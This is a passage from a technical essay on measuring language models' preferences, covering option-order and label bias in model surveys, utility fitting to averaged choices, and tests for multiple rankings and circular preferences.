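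| Method | Temperature | Airports with any probability | Entropy in bits | Share of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 single choices | 0.2 | 1 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 300 single choices | 1.0 | 2 | 0.18 | 100% |
| Stated distribution | 0.2 | 35 | 3.97 | 58% |
| Stated distribution | 1.0 | 34 | 4.25 | 46% |

When asked for a single choice at the lower temperature, the model picked Chicago O'Hare every time. Huang and colleagues conclude that single choices show the model's best guess, whereas stated distributions show its beliefs about all the options. The stated distributions are more detailed, but the study has no data on real travellers, so it can't show that the detail is accurate. The study's argument against reading token probabilities also doesn't apply to a choice between two outcomes, where the probabilities of "A" and "B" are enough.

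Jang and colleagues compared the model's answers to 100 Pew questions with human answers. They used total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. The distance was 0.46 when the model answered as 100 different people and 0.22 when it stated the distribution in one call. Ahnert and colleagues also found that stated distributions matched human groups best.

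These results are about predicting people. GPT-4o's estimate that 70% of Americans hold a view can be accurate even if the model holds no view itself. Asking a model how likely it is to choose the library comes closer to the researcher's question, but the reply is a prediction of its own behaviour and may be wrong. The evidence on which kind of probability is more accurate is also mixed. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* cites a study of health questions in which token probabilities were more accurate than stated ones, particularly for smaller models.

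Jang and colleagues randomly varied the option order, the phrasing and the position of the personal description between calls, and the distance from Pew's results fell from 0.46 to 0.36. With Qwen3-8B, the pooled answers were closer to the distribution the model stated (a distance of 0.29) than to an even split (0.36). If reordering and rephrasing had only added noise, the answers should have moved towards an even split. The difference between the two distances is small, though, and the researchers don't know why changing the order or wording makes the answers reflect the stated distribution.

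### Which reading estimates what

A first-token reading estimates which option the model favours when it must answer immediately, without deliberating. It works well for measuring small differences in how strongly the model favours an option, provided that the options together receive a high probability. With a fixed opening added to the reply, it estimates what the model would choose after that opening, which few users will see.

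Written answers, sampled at the settings people use, estimate what a user would see, including refusals. For a reasoning model, they estimate its choice after deliberation. A researcher who worries about what an AI agent will do should therefore sample complete answers, because an agent that reasons will act on the conclusion it reaches. Sampling introduces random error, and the researcher also needs a reliable way to classify the replies.

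*QSTN* (2025), a software toolkit for giving questionnaires to language models, supports token probabilities, restricted answers, free answers and stated distributions, so a researcher can ask a model the same questions in each way. Suppose the library has a probability of 0.80 at the first token, but the model declines to choose in nine out of ten written replies. Both figures can be right, but reporting only the first would make a model that usually refuses to choose seem to have a clear preference.

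## Surveys of models: what is left after option order is randomised

To survey a language model, researchers give it a published questionnaire and compare its answer probabilities with the percentages of people in different groups who chose each answer. They have used this method to report that a model's opinions resemble those of, for example, moderates or people on low incomes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested whether such comparisons remain valid once the options have appeared in every order. Their study covered 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3. Its figures are now out of date, but the flaw it found can affect any survey that matches a model to a group.

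### Census questions in every order

The 25 questions came from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey, and the 2019 data hold the answers of about 3.2 million people. The researchers described each set of answers by its normalised entropy, which is the entropy divided by the maximum possible for that number of options. It is 0 when one option gets all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely.

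The entropy of people's answers varies greatly between census questions. Answers about sex split almost evenly, while most people answer "No" when asked whether they have given birth in the past twelve months. The base models, which have learned only to continue text, answered both questions with similar entropy. Their entropy depended instead on model size, and larger models gave more even answers whatever the question.

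Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues traced this to a lean towards the letter "A". They averaged the probability of "A" over all option orders and subtracted 1/k, the probability an unbiased model would give it with k options. On a two-option question, a model that always answers "A" scores 0.5. All the models leaned substantially towards or away from "A", and those with a few billion parameters or fewer almost always gave the same answer. With GPT-2, reversing the two answers to the question about sex would have changed the apparent population from mostly one sex to mostly the other.

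In a further test on base models, the researchers shuffled letters and positions separately. The letter usually affected answers more than the position did, especially in small models. They suspected that models give "A" extra probability because it often begins an English sentence, so they replaced the label "B" with "I", which begins sentences even more often. The small models then favoured "I". With less distinctive letters such as R, S and N, the label bias shrank somewhat but the position bias grew, so changing the labels did not solve the problem.

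They then corrected the answers by averaging over every option order, up to a limit of 5,000, since seven options already have 5,040 orders. For OpenAI's models, the limit was 50 because of the cost. They call the result the adjusted survey response.

After this correction, the base models' answers had a normalised entropy of about 1 on every question, whatever the model's size. The differences between base models had come mostly from order and label bias. Instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, varied much more from question to question, but their answers did not generally move closer to the census. Instruction tuning clearly reduced the distance to the census only among the largest models. On average, every model's answers were still closer to an even split than to the national figures or those of any state. GPT-4 came nearest to the census, but its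 answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

### Two ways to arrive at an even split

Because the adjusted response is a plain mean of probabilities, strong bias pulls it towards an even split. The table shows the effect on entropy for four imaginary models answering a question with options x and y.

| Model | Probability of x, listed first | Probability of x, listed second | Entropy with x first | Entropy after averaging |
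|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "A" | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Even in both orders | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Prefers x, with a strong lean to the first option | 98% | 12% | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| Prefers x, with no order bias | 73% | 73% | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The smallest base models were close to the case in the top row, so their averaged answers contain almost no information about their opinions. The larger base models often split their answers nearly evenly before averaging, as in the second row, so the correction did not create the even split.

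The last two models have the same underlying preference for x, with log-odds of 1. After averaging, the one with the order bias has an entropy of 0.99, which is hard to tell from 1 on a chart. Entropy also changes little near an even split, so a 60–40 answer still scores 0.97. A normalised entropy of about 1 therefore rules out strong preferences in a model with little order bias, but it doesn't rule out weak ones, or preferences hidden by the order bias in a heavily biased model.

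The choice of prompt does not seem to explain the result. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the experiments on the models with public weights using eight other prompt styles, including an interview format and questions addressed to "you", and found the same pattern.

### Why a near-even model resembles evenly split groups

Suppose 52% of one group choose x and 48% choose y, while another group splits 90–10. To measure how far a model is from each group, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a model that splits 50–50, the divergence in bits is

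- from the 52–48 group: ½ log₂ (0.50/0.52) + ½ log₂ (0.50/0.48) = 0.001
- from the 90–10 group: ½ log₂ (0.50/0.90) + ½ log₂ (0.50/0.10) = 0.74

By this measure the model is very close to the evenly split group, and a coin would get the same result. The problem remains when the model has a real lean towards x:

| Model's split between x and y | Divergence from the 52–48 group | Divergence from the 90–10 group |
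|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0.001 | 0.74 |
| 60–40 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 70–30 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 80–20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

The model counts as closer to the 90–10 group only once it gives x a probability of about 74%. Averaged over a whole questionnaire, the measure will rank a model whose answers are nearly even closest to whichever group has the most evenly split answers.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern among the census groups, both before and after averaging over orders. They also found it in two collections of opinion questions, with about 1,500 from Pew's surveys of Americans and about 2,300 from international surveys. The pattern offers a simple explanation for some findings of *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which introduced this way of surveying models. The paper reported that base models were most aligned with people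 who had lower incomes, were politically moderate, or were Protestant or Catholic, and poorly aligned with people who were widowed or over 65. On the same questions, the well-represented groups had the most even answers when people were grouped by income, ideology or religion, while widowed people had the least even answers of the marital-status groups and people over 65 the least even of the age groups.

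Santurkar and colleagues also reported that training on human feedback moved models' answers towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest this could come from order and label bias. With options in the original order, three large chat models were exceptions to the link between alignment and evenness, but the researchers did not find the same exception after averaging over orders.

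Averaging removed apparent differences between models but left the ranking of groups much as it was. The ranking reflected the groups more than the models. Averaging also did not make the models resemble individual people. When models filled in the whole census form one question at a time, a trained classifier could tell their forms from real ones with over 90% accuracy, with or without averaging.

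### What census questions cannot show

A language model has no sex, health insurance or recent births, and the census form asks about "this person" without saying who that is. A model might reasonably spread its answers across the options, or give the proportions it would expect in the population. A near-even answer to such a question shows that the model does not imitate the American population well, but not that it has no values.

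The opinion surveys are more relevant to the question, and there too the answers of every model tested were closer to an even split than to those of any group of people. But the researchers left OpenAI's models out of that repeat because of the cost. The averaged answers also have the shrinkage problem described above. And a model is a single respondent, so if it always gave the view held by 60% of a group, its answers would differ greatly from the group's 60–40 split even though it agreed with most members.

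Averaging does not always leave an even split between the options. In the MoralChoice survey, four commercial models still agreed closely with one another about contested moral choices after averaging over both option orders and three question templates.

### Reversing the World Values Survey

Rupprecht and colleagues measured the effect of option order but did not correct for it. They asked nine instruction-tuned models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Gemini 1.5 Pro, questions from the World Values Survey in 167,400 interviews. One of their eleven alterations reversed the answer options. Others removed "Don't know", added or dropped a middle option, introduced typos, or rephrased the question.

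All nine models tested by Rupprecht and colleagues favoured the last option, to different degrees. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found a bias towards "A", which was usually the first option. The two studies used different models, and Rupprecht and colleagues collected written answers instead of probabilities, so either difference might explain the contrast. Rupprecht and colleagues also renumbered the options when they reversed them, so that "1: Very important" became "5: Very important". The models could equally have been favouring the highest number. A researcher who corrects for a first-option bias found in another study could make the error in her own data worse if her models favour the last option.

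Option order even affected whether a model appeared to have an opinion. Rupprecht and colleagues counted "Don't know" together with unusable replies. Reversing the usual order of the options cut this combined share from 40% to 8% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 19% to 2% for Llama 3.1 8B, but raised it from 15% to 28% for Llama 3.2 1B. If a researcher drops these answers before averaging over the two orders, the results for each order will cover different sets of questions. Surveys run with and without a neutral option, described in a later section, have the same problem.

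When the form of a question was altered, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often gave exactly the same distribution of 25 answers on more than half of the questions, whereas Llama 3.2 1B did so on fewer than 5% on average. Averaging over option orders would therefore leave many of the large models' answers unchanged.

The low figure for the small model is harder to interpret. If a model answered a two-option question by tossing a coin, two sets of 25 answers would have the same split only about 11% of the time, even if the form of the question had no effect. The small models also gave more varied answers when the researchers repeated the same prompt, so part of their apparent sensitivity to form must be due to chance.

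Reversing the option list and paraphrasing the question together produced the fewest exact matches for every model except Phi-3.5-mini. Averaging over option order with a single wording would not remove the changes caused by paraphrasing.

### GYROval: stable rankings with a fixed order

GYROval, the benchmark by Didenko and colleagues, places models on two scales that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from sacred to secular values, and the other from obedience to emancipative values, meaning personal freedom and equality. Each of the benchmark's 224 scenarios offers two defensible actions, and a model's score is the share of its answers at the secular or emancipative end. Didenko and colleagues tested twenty models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

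To test whether models keep the same ranking when circumstances change, the study compared rankings across four roles for the model (for example, giving advice or judging someone else's behaviour), seven themes, two languages and two temperatures. In every comparison, the rankings agreed more than chance would predict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both scales, but models in the middle moved a great deal, and T-lite went from 19th to 4th on one scale.

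The scores were less stable. Averaged over all models, 57% of answers were at the secular or emancipative end when the model acted as an agent, and 80% when it judged another person's behaviour. The two roles have different scenarios, which may explain part of the gap.

The main experiment always showed the options in the same order. The researchers' word-based check could identify the secular or emancipative option in 141 items, and it was Option 2 in 129 of them. Suppose two models have no preference based on content, but one picks Option 2 60% of the time because of its position. If the other items follow the same pattern, that model will score 0.915 × 0.6 + 0.085 × 0.4, or about 0.58, against 0.50 for the other. Changing the role, theme, language or temperature doesn't change which option comes second, so the model that favours Option 2 could rank higher in every comparison. This position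 bias would make the rankings look more stable.

Didenko and colleagues point out that such a habit would add a constant amount to a model's score. Their pilot study with both orders found no substantial effect, but their records do not include the number of items, the models or the size of the effects. They plan to repeat the test in both orders for some of the models and measure, among other things, how often a model's choice flips. This would take a modest amount of computation, since most of the repeated sampling in the main experiment added little. They asked most models each question 30 times at temperature 0, and the median model gave the same answer about 99.5% of the time.

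Swapping the options would still leave an imbalance in their wording. Option 2 is longer on average (73 characters against 68) and contains more hedging words. If a model prefers cautious phrasing, it will tend to favour the same option in either position, and averaging over orders will count this as a preference for secular or emancipative values.

Models' tendency to agree with a statement whatever it claims also persists after reordering. Didenko and colleagues summarise work by Meyer and co-authors, who gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. Many such questionnaires pair statements that point in opposite directions, such as enjoying parties and avoiding them. Among people, scores on the two kinds of statement correlated at between −0.69 and −0.82. Among the models the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81, so the models that agreed most with one kind of statement also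 tended to agree most with its opposite. The result held when the researchers reversed the answer scale.

### Training a preference into an option number

In those surveys, nobody knows what the models' opinions ought to be. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) created the preferences and then measured them. They selected Pew questions on which the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. They then trained three base models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, varying one group's share of the examples from 0% to 100%.

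Before this training, the base models picked the first option on at least 94.9% of questions in every set. A survey that used only one option order would have attributed to them whichever opinion was listed first, and Liu and colleagues do not treat these answers as values.

To measure the effect of training, they counted how many of a model's answers matched each group's majority. The agreement score is the first group's share of those matches. On questions the training had covered in other wordings, the models exaggerated the mixture of the two groups in the training data. With Llama 3.1 8B and the party questions, the agreement score was on average 12 points further from one half than the first group's proportion in the training data.

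They then tested the trained models with four other prompts. Two prompts changed only the framing, for example by asking which statement was closer to the model's own view, and had a limited effect. Another reversed the order of the options but kept the numbers ascending. In most cases this reversed the trend, so training on more Democratic answers made a model's choices less Democratic.

On a question with four options, most Democrats might choose option 1 and most Republicans option 4. A model trained on the Democratic answers learns to choose 1. When the options are reversed, the Democratic answer becomes option 4. A model that had learned the opinion would now choose 4, but one that had learned the number would still choose 1 and would count as Republican. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had learned preferences attached to the option labels. Replacing the numbers with letters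 also weakened the effect of training, slightly for one training method and strongly for others.

If the agreement score were 0.9 in the usual order and 0.1 in the reversed one, the average would be 0.5, the same as for a model trained on an equal mixture of the two groups' answers. The averages would correctly show that neither model reliably holds Democratic opinions, but they would hide a strong effect of training that is visible in the original order.

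It is less clear whether the models also learned something about the opinions. Training shifted their answers on questions it had not covered, which could reflect a broader political or religious outlook or just a preference for high-numbered answers. On 67% of the religion questions used in training, the majority answer among evangelical Protestants had a higher number than the comparison group's. A model that had learned only to prefer high numbers would therefore move towards evangelicals on new questions too, if those had the same imbalance.

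Liu and colleagues also had the trained models answer ordinary test questions, then trained smaller "student" models on those answers. The students shifted towards their teachers' preferences even when the answers were written solutions to maths problems with no option numbers, which the researchers take as evidence that option numbers alone do not explain the transfer. The effect was small, with average gaps between students of 1.5 to 5.6 points on questions that the teachers' training had covered, compared with 63 points between the teachers. Averaging the students' scores over both option orders would help to show whether they had inherited an opinion or a habit of choosing certain numbers.

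Liu and colleagues also found that order affected models they had not trained. They gave the five prompts to the standard instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and counted how often the opinion chosen under one prompt differed from that chosen under each of the others. The reversed list produced the most disagreement in all three models, with 47% to 51% of answers differing on average, compared with 28% to 45% for the other four prompts.

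## Preference models fitted to averaged choices: does averaging reveal indifference or create it?

Some researchers fit a statistical model to the averaged choices to give every outcome a score, and they interpret the scores as the language model's values. Mazeika and colleagues did this for 23 language models. Every score depends partly on their decision to treat answering "A" in both orders as indifference rather than as a position bias that hides a preference.

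### From averaged choices to utilities

The prompt describes two outcomes as observations about the world and asks, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, usually ten times per order, and pooled the counts. An outcome chosen 13 times out of 20 therefore has a preference probability of 0.65.

They then fit a random utility model, in which each outcome has a noisy score and the higher draw wins. Their version goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. The score of outcome o follows a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o), and the draws for different outcomes are independent, so

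P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the library has a mean of 1, the shelter a mean of 0, and both a variance of 1, the fraction is 1/√2 and the library wins with probability 0.76. A program adjusts all the means and variances until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible. Whatever the variances, the formula gives exactly one half only when the two means are equal, so an even average pulls two outcomes towards the same utility.

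500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about. The program starts with a random selection of pairs, fits the model, and then adds pairs whose fitted means are close and whose outcomes it has rarely compared. This saves queries, but it fills the data with close comparisons, where option order most often decides the answer. How order effects are handled therefore matters more than it would with a random sample of pairs.

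The researchers concluded from three results that large models have coherent values. In the largest models, the probability that three outcomes form a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x) was below 1%, whereas a model choosing at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The fitted scores predicted choices on held-out pairs better as models grew. The researchers could also predict utilities from the models' internal activations with a linear formula, and in larger models this worked almost as well as fitting a separate score to each outcome.

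The scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also correlated strongly across seven languages, several labelling schemes, text with typos, and prompts that put the question after a long programming task. These correlations are weak evidence about what the even averages mean. The outcomes include things as different as receiving a kayak and an asteroid devastating the Earth, so their ranking would stay much the same even if the results of all the close comparisons changed.

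### Reading "always A" as indifference

Mazeika and colleagues defend their reading of even averages in an appendix. They found that order effects become rarer as models grow but do not disappear. When swapping the options changed GPT-4o's choice, it usually answered "A" both times, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually answered "B". Each model leaned toward the same letter in all the uncertain pairs they examined.

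They argue that an indifferent respondent's letter is a placeholder. Such a respondent can toss a coin or always give the same letter, and averaging over both orders gives 50–50 either way. On this view, a model can show order effects and still have a full set of preferences, and the effects occur on pairs where it has no strong opinion.

They support this with two observations. Across a wide range of models, the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices much better when the researchers averaged over both orders than when they did not. The other observation is an example in which GPT-4o chose between a sum of money and a car:

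| Sum of money | GPT-4o's answers in the two orders |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | The car both times |
| $3,000 | "A" both times |
| $10,000 | The money both times |

GPT-4o's choice changes sensibly with the amount, and "A" appears only in the middle, where the two options are closest in value. The researchers take this as a sign that GPT-4o was indifferent at $3,000.

### Why the better fit does not settle it

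The random utility model has no term for position, so any effect of order on the answers counts as noise. Averaging over both orders reduces that noise, whatever its cause.

An imaginary language model has a definite preference in each of five pairs of outcomes, with strengths of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 6 in log-odds, and coming first adds 3 to the log-odds of either option. At temperature 0, the model always picks its preferred outcome when that outcome comes first, but picks it in second place only if the preference is stronger than 3. A researcher who asks each question in one random order will, on average, see the preferred outcome win half the time in the first three pairs and every time in the last two, or 70% of the time overall. If she instead averages the model's probabilities over both orders, the preferred outcome comes out above one half in all five pairs.

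Utilities fitted to the averages would predict far better than utilities fitted to single orders, even though this model is never indifferent. The fit would also improve if "always A" expressed indifference, or if it were a habit unrelated to either outcome. The improvement is a good reason to average, but it doesn't help decide between these explanations, so Mazeika and colleagues overstate the case when they call it strong evidence that order effects are a learned way to indicate neutrality.

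A more informative comparison would include a preference model with a position term, and would test how well every preference model predicts the same raw answers, given the order in which the language model saw the options.

### Two explanations of the $3,000 car

The car example has the same weakness. Suppose GPT-4o prefers the money to the car with strength D, which grows with the amount of money, and the option labelled "A" has a fixed advantage b. At temperature 0, the model will answer "A" in both orders when D is between −b and b, choose the car in both orders when D is below −b, and choose the money in both orders when D is above b. GPT-4o's answers followed this pattern.

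To compare the two explanations, suppose that D = 3 ln(m/3,000), where m is the amount in dollars, and that b = 2. The band then runs from about $1,500 to $5,800. The alternative model is indifferent throughout the band and also leans towards "A" by 2 there, but has no lean outside it. The table gives the log-odds of choosing the money.

| Amount | Fixed bias: money first | Fixed bias: money second | Fixed bias: average | Indifference: money first | Indifference: money second | Indifference: average |
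|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −1.3 | −5.3 | −3.3 | −3.3 | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| $2,000 | 0.8 | −3.2 | −1.2 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| $3,000 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| $4,500 | 3.2 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| $10,000 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

A positive number means that the model is more likely to choose the money, so both explanations predict the same most likely letter at every amount. But inside the band, the average rises with the amount if the bias is fixed and stays at zero if the model is indifferent. Outside the band, a fixed bias still makes the numbers for the two orders differ, even at $10,000, where the model would choose the money in either order.

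Either difference would work as a test, and the researcher needs only first-token probabilities at a few dollar amounts. Counting answers can also work if the bias is moderate. At $4,500 with a fixed bias of 2, the probability of choosing the money is 0.96 when it comes first and 0.31 when it comes second, an average of 0.64. The researcher would need about 25 answers in each order to distinguish that average reliably from one half.

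The example in the appendix has only one amount inside the band, so it cannot show whether the average rises.

A flat average across prices is also hard to interpret as indifference. If GPT-4o were indifferent between the car and $2,000, and also between the car and $4,500, a random utility model would have to give all three the same mean utility. GPT-4o would then also be indifferent between $2,000 and $4,500, which is hard to believe. A utility function that increases with money allows indifference at only one price.

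Philosophers call a respondent's preferences incomplete, rather than indifferent, when it cannot choose between two things and still cannot after a clear improvement to one of them. Such a respondent has no ranking of the two at all. Mazeika and colleagues allow for this in their background section, where they call it a preferential gap, but their fitted model places every outcome on one scale. So if the average rises inside the band, "always A" masked a preference, and if it stays flat, one scale is the wrong description of those pairs. The indifference reading is safe only if the band is very narrow.

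### What this does to exchange rates

The best-known numbers in the study are exchange rates, and they depend on more than the ranking. For each good, such as lives saved in a given country, the researchers fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + k

to the utilities of different quantities N, then worked out how much of one good equals a given amount of another. They reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

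If two goods have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is exp((k₁ − k₂)/a). Because of the exponential, a small error in a utility becomes a large error in the rate. With a slope of 0.5, a difference of 1.15 between the two values of k gives a rate of about 10, and a difference of 1.35 gives about 15.

When there is position bias, the plain mean of two probabilities shrinks small gaps between utilities more than large ones, so it can distort the size of the rates even when the order of the countries is correct. If the bias shrank all gaps in the same proportion, a and k would shrink together and the rates would not change. Position bias also makes it hard to locate the point where two goods are equal. In the car example, GPT-4o's consistent answers show only that it values the car at between $1,000 and $10,000.

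### Giving position a utility of its own

Instead of averaging the bias away, a researcher can estimate it. The Bradley–Terry model is a close relative of Thurstone's in which the log-odds of x over y are the difference between two scores, θ(x) − θ(y). Davidson and Beaver's 1977 work, the source of the position model in DIAL, points to an extra term:

log-odds of x over y when x is first = θ(x) − θ(y) + b

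Standard logistic regression software can fit this model to the raw answers. Each outcome has a column that holds 1 if the outcome came first, −1 if it came second and 0 if it was absent. The constant is the bias, b. For 500 outcomes, the model estimates 499 free scores and b.

The additive assumption can't be tested with a single pair, but it can be tested with thousands of pairs that share 500 scores. If the bias is constant, the regression should predict the answers to new pairs in either order.

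A more flexible version treats position as part of the outcome. "The library receives £1,000, listed first" and "the library receives £1,000, listed second" become two outcomes with separate utilities, and the difference between those utilities is the value of the better slot. With the numbers in the table above, coming first instead of second adds 4 to the log-odds, as much as multiplying the money by 3.8, so the model would choose $1,600 in the first slot about as often as $6,000 in the second. When a place in the list is worth more than most of the outcomes, there is reason to treat the remaining utilities with caution.

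The flexible version also shows whether the slot adds more utility to some outcomes than to others, which a constant b cannot capture. If it does, the model still can't identify an outcome's real utility, because the data don't show whether that is its utility in the first slot, its utility in the second or the average of the two.

Anyone who accepts the indifference reading will object that such a price is meaningless, because a person who ticks the first box out of indifference would not pay to tick it. The objection is fair if the lean towards "A" appears only in close pairs. A constant b would then be the wrong model, because it would apply the lean to pairs that don't have it.

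The raw answers can show whether averaging is fair. A researcher could fit three models, one with no position term, one with a constant position term b, and one whose position term operates only when two scores are close, and compare how well they predict held-out answers in each order. The appendix's finding that GPT-4o's uncertain pairs all lean the same way doesn't help to choose between these models, because a constant b and a constant placeholder letter would both produce that pattern.

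### One ordering or several

An even average could also come from a model that switches between several rankings. If half its answers follow a ranking that puts the library first and half follow one that puts the shelter first, the average is 50–50, even though none of the answers reflects indifference.

Voting theory has studied this kind of mixture since the Marquis de Condorcet described it in the eighteenth century. Suppose a model uses three rankings equally often:

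- x, y, z
- y, z, x
- z, x, y

Suppose a model ranks three options x > y > z under one prompt format, y > z > x under a second, and z > x > y under a third. If the three formats are weighted equally, the model chooses x over y two times in three, y over z two times in three, and z over x two times in three. Each ranking is consistent, but the pooled answers form a cycle.

Chawla and colleagues looked for this pattern in seven open models. They asked each model to compare every pair within four sets of 50 items. Two sets had right answers (which city has the larger population, and which isotope has the longer half-life). The other two asked for judgments about which joke is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The people were characters from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars.

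Their test checks for strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if a model prefers x to y and y to z, its preference for x over z is at least as strong as the stronger of those two preferences. They measured how far the answers fell short of this on average, and compared the shortfall with what chance would produce if the model had one ranking. The shortfall was too large to be chance in nearly every combination of model and task.

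In one example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would hit the male athlete rather than the male executive, and the male executive rather than the old woman, but it strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete.

The researchers conclude that no single ranking with random noise can explain the results. Their claim covers noise with the same distribution for every item, but the Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted allows the noise to differ between items. Suppose x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 5. Then x beats y with probability 0.92, y beats z with probability 0.58, and x beats z with probability only 0.65. This violates strong transitivity, even though the items have a single ranking. But unequal noise cannot produce a full cycle like the one with the athlete, because in that model the outcome with the higher mean always wins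 with probability above one half. The cycles are therefore better evidence against a single ranking than the violations of strong transitivity.

To rule out wording and order as the cause, Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of four wordings and two orders. The excess remained in every one. Fixing the wording does remove the effect of pooling across wordings. Fixing the order, though, leaves position bias in place, and position bias can create cycles by itself. Take three outcomes with scores of 0, 2 and 4, a bias of 3 towards the first option, and a list that always puts the lower-scoring outcome first:

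| Pair, in the order shown | Log-odds of the first outcome | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 against 2 | 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 | 0 |
| 2 against 4 | 2 − 4 + 3 = 1 | 2 |
| 0 against 4 | 0 − 4 + 3 = −1 | 4 |

The choices form a cycle even though the model has one ranking and a constant bias. If the researcher pools equal numbers of answers from both orders, the cycle disappears, because the averaged probability always rises with the difference between two scores. The test on the pooled data therefore rules out a constant position bias as the cause of a cycle, but not an effect of wording. The test on the separate conditions rules out wording but not position bias. Averaging the two orders within a single wording would rule out both, though a bias that varies with the content of the pair could still produce a cycle.

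### Counting the rankings

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five rankings. Ranking k has a weight πₖ, its own score θₖ for each item, and a probability αₖ that the language model ignores the items and tosses a coin:

P(x over y) = Σₖ πₖ · [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · σ(θₖ(x) − θₖ(y)) ]

The formula includes a coin flip because models sometimes declined to judge and announced a random choice. It has no position term, so any order effect that survives the balancing must show up elsewhere, perhaps as an extra ranking.

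They summarise the weights as an effective number of rankings. Two rankings with equal weights count as 2, and two weighted 90 to 10 count as 1.4.

| Respondent | Moral Machine | City populations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.11 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Human votes | 2.57 | – |

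The researchers also held out a fifth of the pairs at a time, and in most cases a mixture of several rankings predicted the missing answers at least as well as a single ranking. The mixture improved predictions most on the Moral Machine and the half-lives.

The highest counts of rankings are unreliable. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, and it cannot report more than five. The researchers also have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models, for example from the reasoning the models write before answering.

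The city population results make it harder to interpret the rankings as value systems. OLMo 3 7B has almost five rankings of American cities by population, though only one ranking is correct. DeepSeek-R1 put Denver third in two of its rankings, which together had a weight of 41%, and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, but they interpret the Moral Machine results as plural values. The statistical pattern is the same in both tasks, so the different interpretations depend on knowing that only the population question has a correct answer.

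The human votes came from many people, so they give some idea of what a real mixture looks like. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, spares children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, spares doctors and executives. Gemma 4's single ranking resembles the first.

Mazeika and colleagues found almost no cycles in their largest models. The Moral Machine items are all single pedestrians who differ in a few traits, whereas the outcomes Mazeika and colleagues compared are much further apart, so few of their triples are close enough to form a cycle. An averaged ranking could therefore be accurate for the large differences between outcomes and still misdescribe the small ones, where the order effects also occur.

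### Improving one option step by step

The test inside the band relies on making one option gradually better. Ajayi and colleagues built a large experiment on the same principle, though not to study position bias. If a model prefers an improved outcome to the original, and the original to some alternative, but doesn't prefer the improved outcome to that alternative, its preferences are circular.

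The researchers started from the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used. For each suitable outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a ladder of seven versions, from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. Human checkers picked out ladders that needed revision, and GPT-5.5 judged whether each step was a real improvement. After these checks, 100 ladders remained. The researchers then had each model configuration choose between every version and each of 30 fixed statements, ten times in each order. This produced 3,000 curves per configuration, each showing how often an outcome was chosen over one of the statements as the outcome improved.

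A curve passes the main test if it never falls. Across 16 configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. A second measure is the share of curves with a statistically clear upward trend.

| Configuration | Curves that never fall | Curves with a clear upward trend |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5, no reasoning | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super, no reasoning | 71.9% | 89.6% |
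| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, no reasoning | 25.3% | 86.1% |

When the researchers asked models to compare two steps of the same ladder directly, the models chose the better one 97.3% of the time. The models could therefore identify the better step, but their choices often failed to reflect the improvement when the steps were compared with other statements. The researchers conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are.

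A constant position bias is unlikely to explain the failures. At temperature 0, a model with one ranking and a fixed bias would choose the option in neither order on the low steps, in one order on the middle steps and in both orders on the high steps. Its curve would go 0, 0, ½, ½, ½, 1, 1 and never fall. A dip requires something that changes from one step to the next, such as a preference or position bias that depends on the exact wording.

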